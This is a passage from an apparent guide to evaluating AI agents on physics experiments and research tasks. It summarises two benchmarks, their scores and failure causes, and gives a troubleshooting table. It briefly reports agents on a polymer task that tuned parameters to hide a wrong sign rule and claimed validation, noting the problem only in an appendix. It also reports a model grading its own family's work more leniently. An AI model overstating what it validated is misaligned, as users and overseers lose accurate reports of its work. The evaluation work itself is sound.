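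*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 37 real condensed-matter physics experiments rebuilt as virtual instruments. An agent might have to vary a current at several temperatures to find where a material starts to superconduct, or scan a surface and measure the height of its atomic steps. The instruments mostly replay recorded data, so they leave out some difficulties of a live experiment, such as drift.

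Ten combinations of model and commercial coding agent attempted each task five times, for 1,850 runs. Language models graded the results, and the average score was 1.89 out of 4. The agents met 70 to 83% of the criteria for taking measurements but only 28 to 46% of those for analysing them. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the missed criteria.

Cai and colleagues then gave the agents clean data and asked only for the analysis. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.46 to 0.79 out of 1, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score at its highest effort rose from 0.44 to 0.81. Every other combination improved too. Overall, providing clean data closed about two thirds of the gap between measurement and analysis.

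The agents could therefore do much of the analysis that they had failed to do in a full session. The long context may have distracted them, or they may have collected the wrong data, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. A builder can test them by giving an agent its own measurements in a fresh context. If the analysis improves, the scaffold should always pass the measurements to a fresh context. The gain would come from the scaffold alone, and Corral's two simple loops couldn't reveal gains of this kind.

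The team also used a program to generate 47 tasks from published papers and had an expert review these tasks. Agents averaged 3.07 on them, compared with 1.88 on the tasks that experimentalists wrote. A laboratory that tests its agent only on generated tasks is likely to overestimate the agent's ability.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, each from a project that had taken at least two weeks. The agent receives a short brief and has up to ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. It passes only if the numbers satisfy every automatic check and the work meets every requirement that the physicist considered essential for the work to be valid.

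The best of 26 combinations of model and agent program, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 27.4% of its attempts. It got the numbers right in 45.8% of them, which means that many attempts had correct results but failed on other essential requirements. GPT-6 Astra in Codex came second, passing 23.2%.

Each agent attempted every task three times. If Astra's chance of passing had been the same on every task, it would have passed 55% of the tasks at least once. It passed only 30%, so it mostly failed on the same tasks each time. For Opus, the expected figure was 62% and the actual figure was 45%. Retrying would probably help Opus more than Astra.

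Physicists read all 168 of Astra's trajectories from a slightly lower effort setting and identified one or more causes for each failure. Of the 143 failures, 48% involved reasoning that was not rigorous enough, 34% a lack of expert intuition, 27% poor use of the literature, and 26% instructions that the agent missed or misunderstood. Gaps in physics knowledge were less common.

In a typical lapse in rigour, the agents checked a result with a test that relied on the same wrong assumption. On a polymer task, they kept an incorrect sign rule, adjusted other parameters to compensate, and claimed to have validated the model, although they described the unresolved problem in an appendix. On a cosmology task, their program reported a precise measurement even for data with no signal. Most laboratories would catch that kind of error by running a blank sample.

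The readers found that nine attempts had been wrongly failed because of a grading mistake or a flaw in the task. Correcting these raised Astra's pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. Results also depended on the grader, which was mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded attempts by its own model, it passed eight that Sol had failed and failed one that Sol had passed. On Astra's attempts, those counts were three and two. Using a grader from a different model family than the agent is safer, as is having an expert read some of the failures before trying to fix the agent.

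### From symptom to remedy

The causes in this table are starting points, and a builder should confirm each one by changing only the suspected part of the agent and rerunning the test.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The program often can't read the agent's actions | The action format doesn't suit the base model | Structured calls, or automatic repair of small errors |
| The agent repeats an action without learning anything new | It isn't using the result, or the error message is too vague | A repeat detector and more specific error messages |
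| The measurements are good but the conclusion is wrong | A crowded context or weak analysis | The same analysis in a fresh context, then a stronger model if that fails |
| The agent notices a contradiction but keeps its answer | Nothing requires it to revise the hypothesis | A record of evidence for and against each candidate, checked before the run can finish |
| The result passes the agent's own check but no other | The check relies on the same assumption as the result | A blank, a known sample or an independent method |
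| The same task sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails | Chance errors | Retries, if a program can recognise a correct result |
| The same task fails every time | A missing tool, fact or procedure | An expert's written method, or a new tool |
| An expert disagrees with the score | A faulty grader or an ambiguous task | Corrected grading before any change to the agent |
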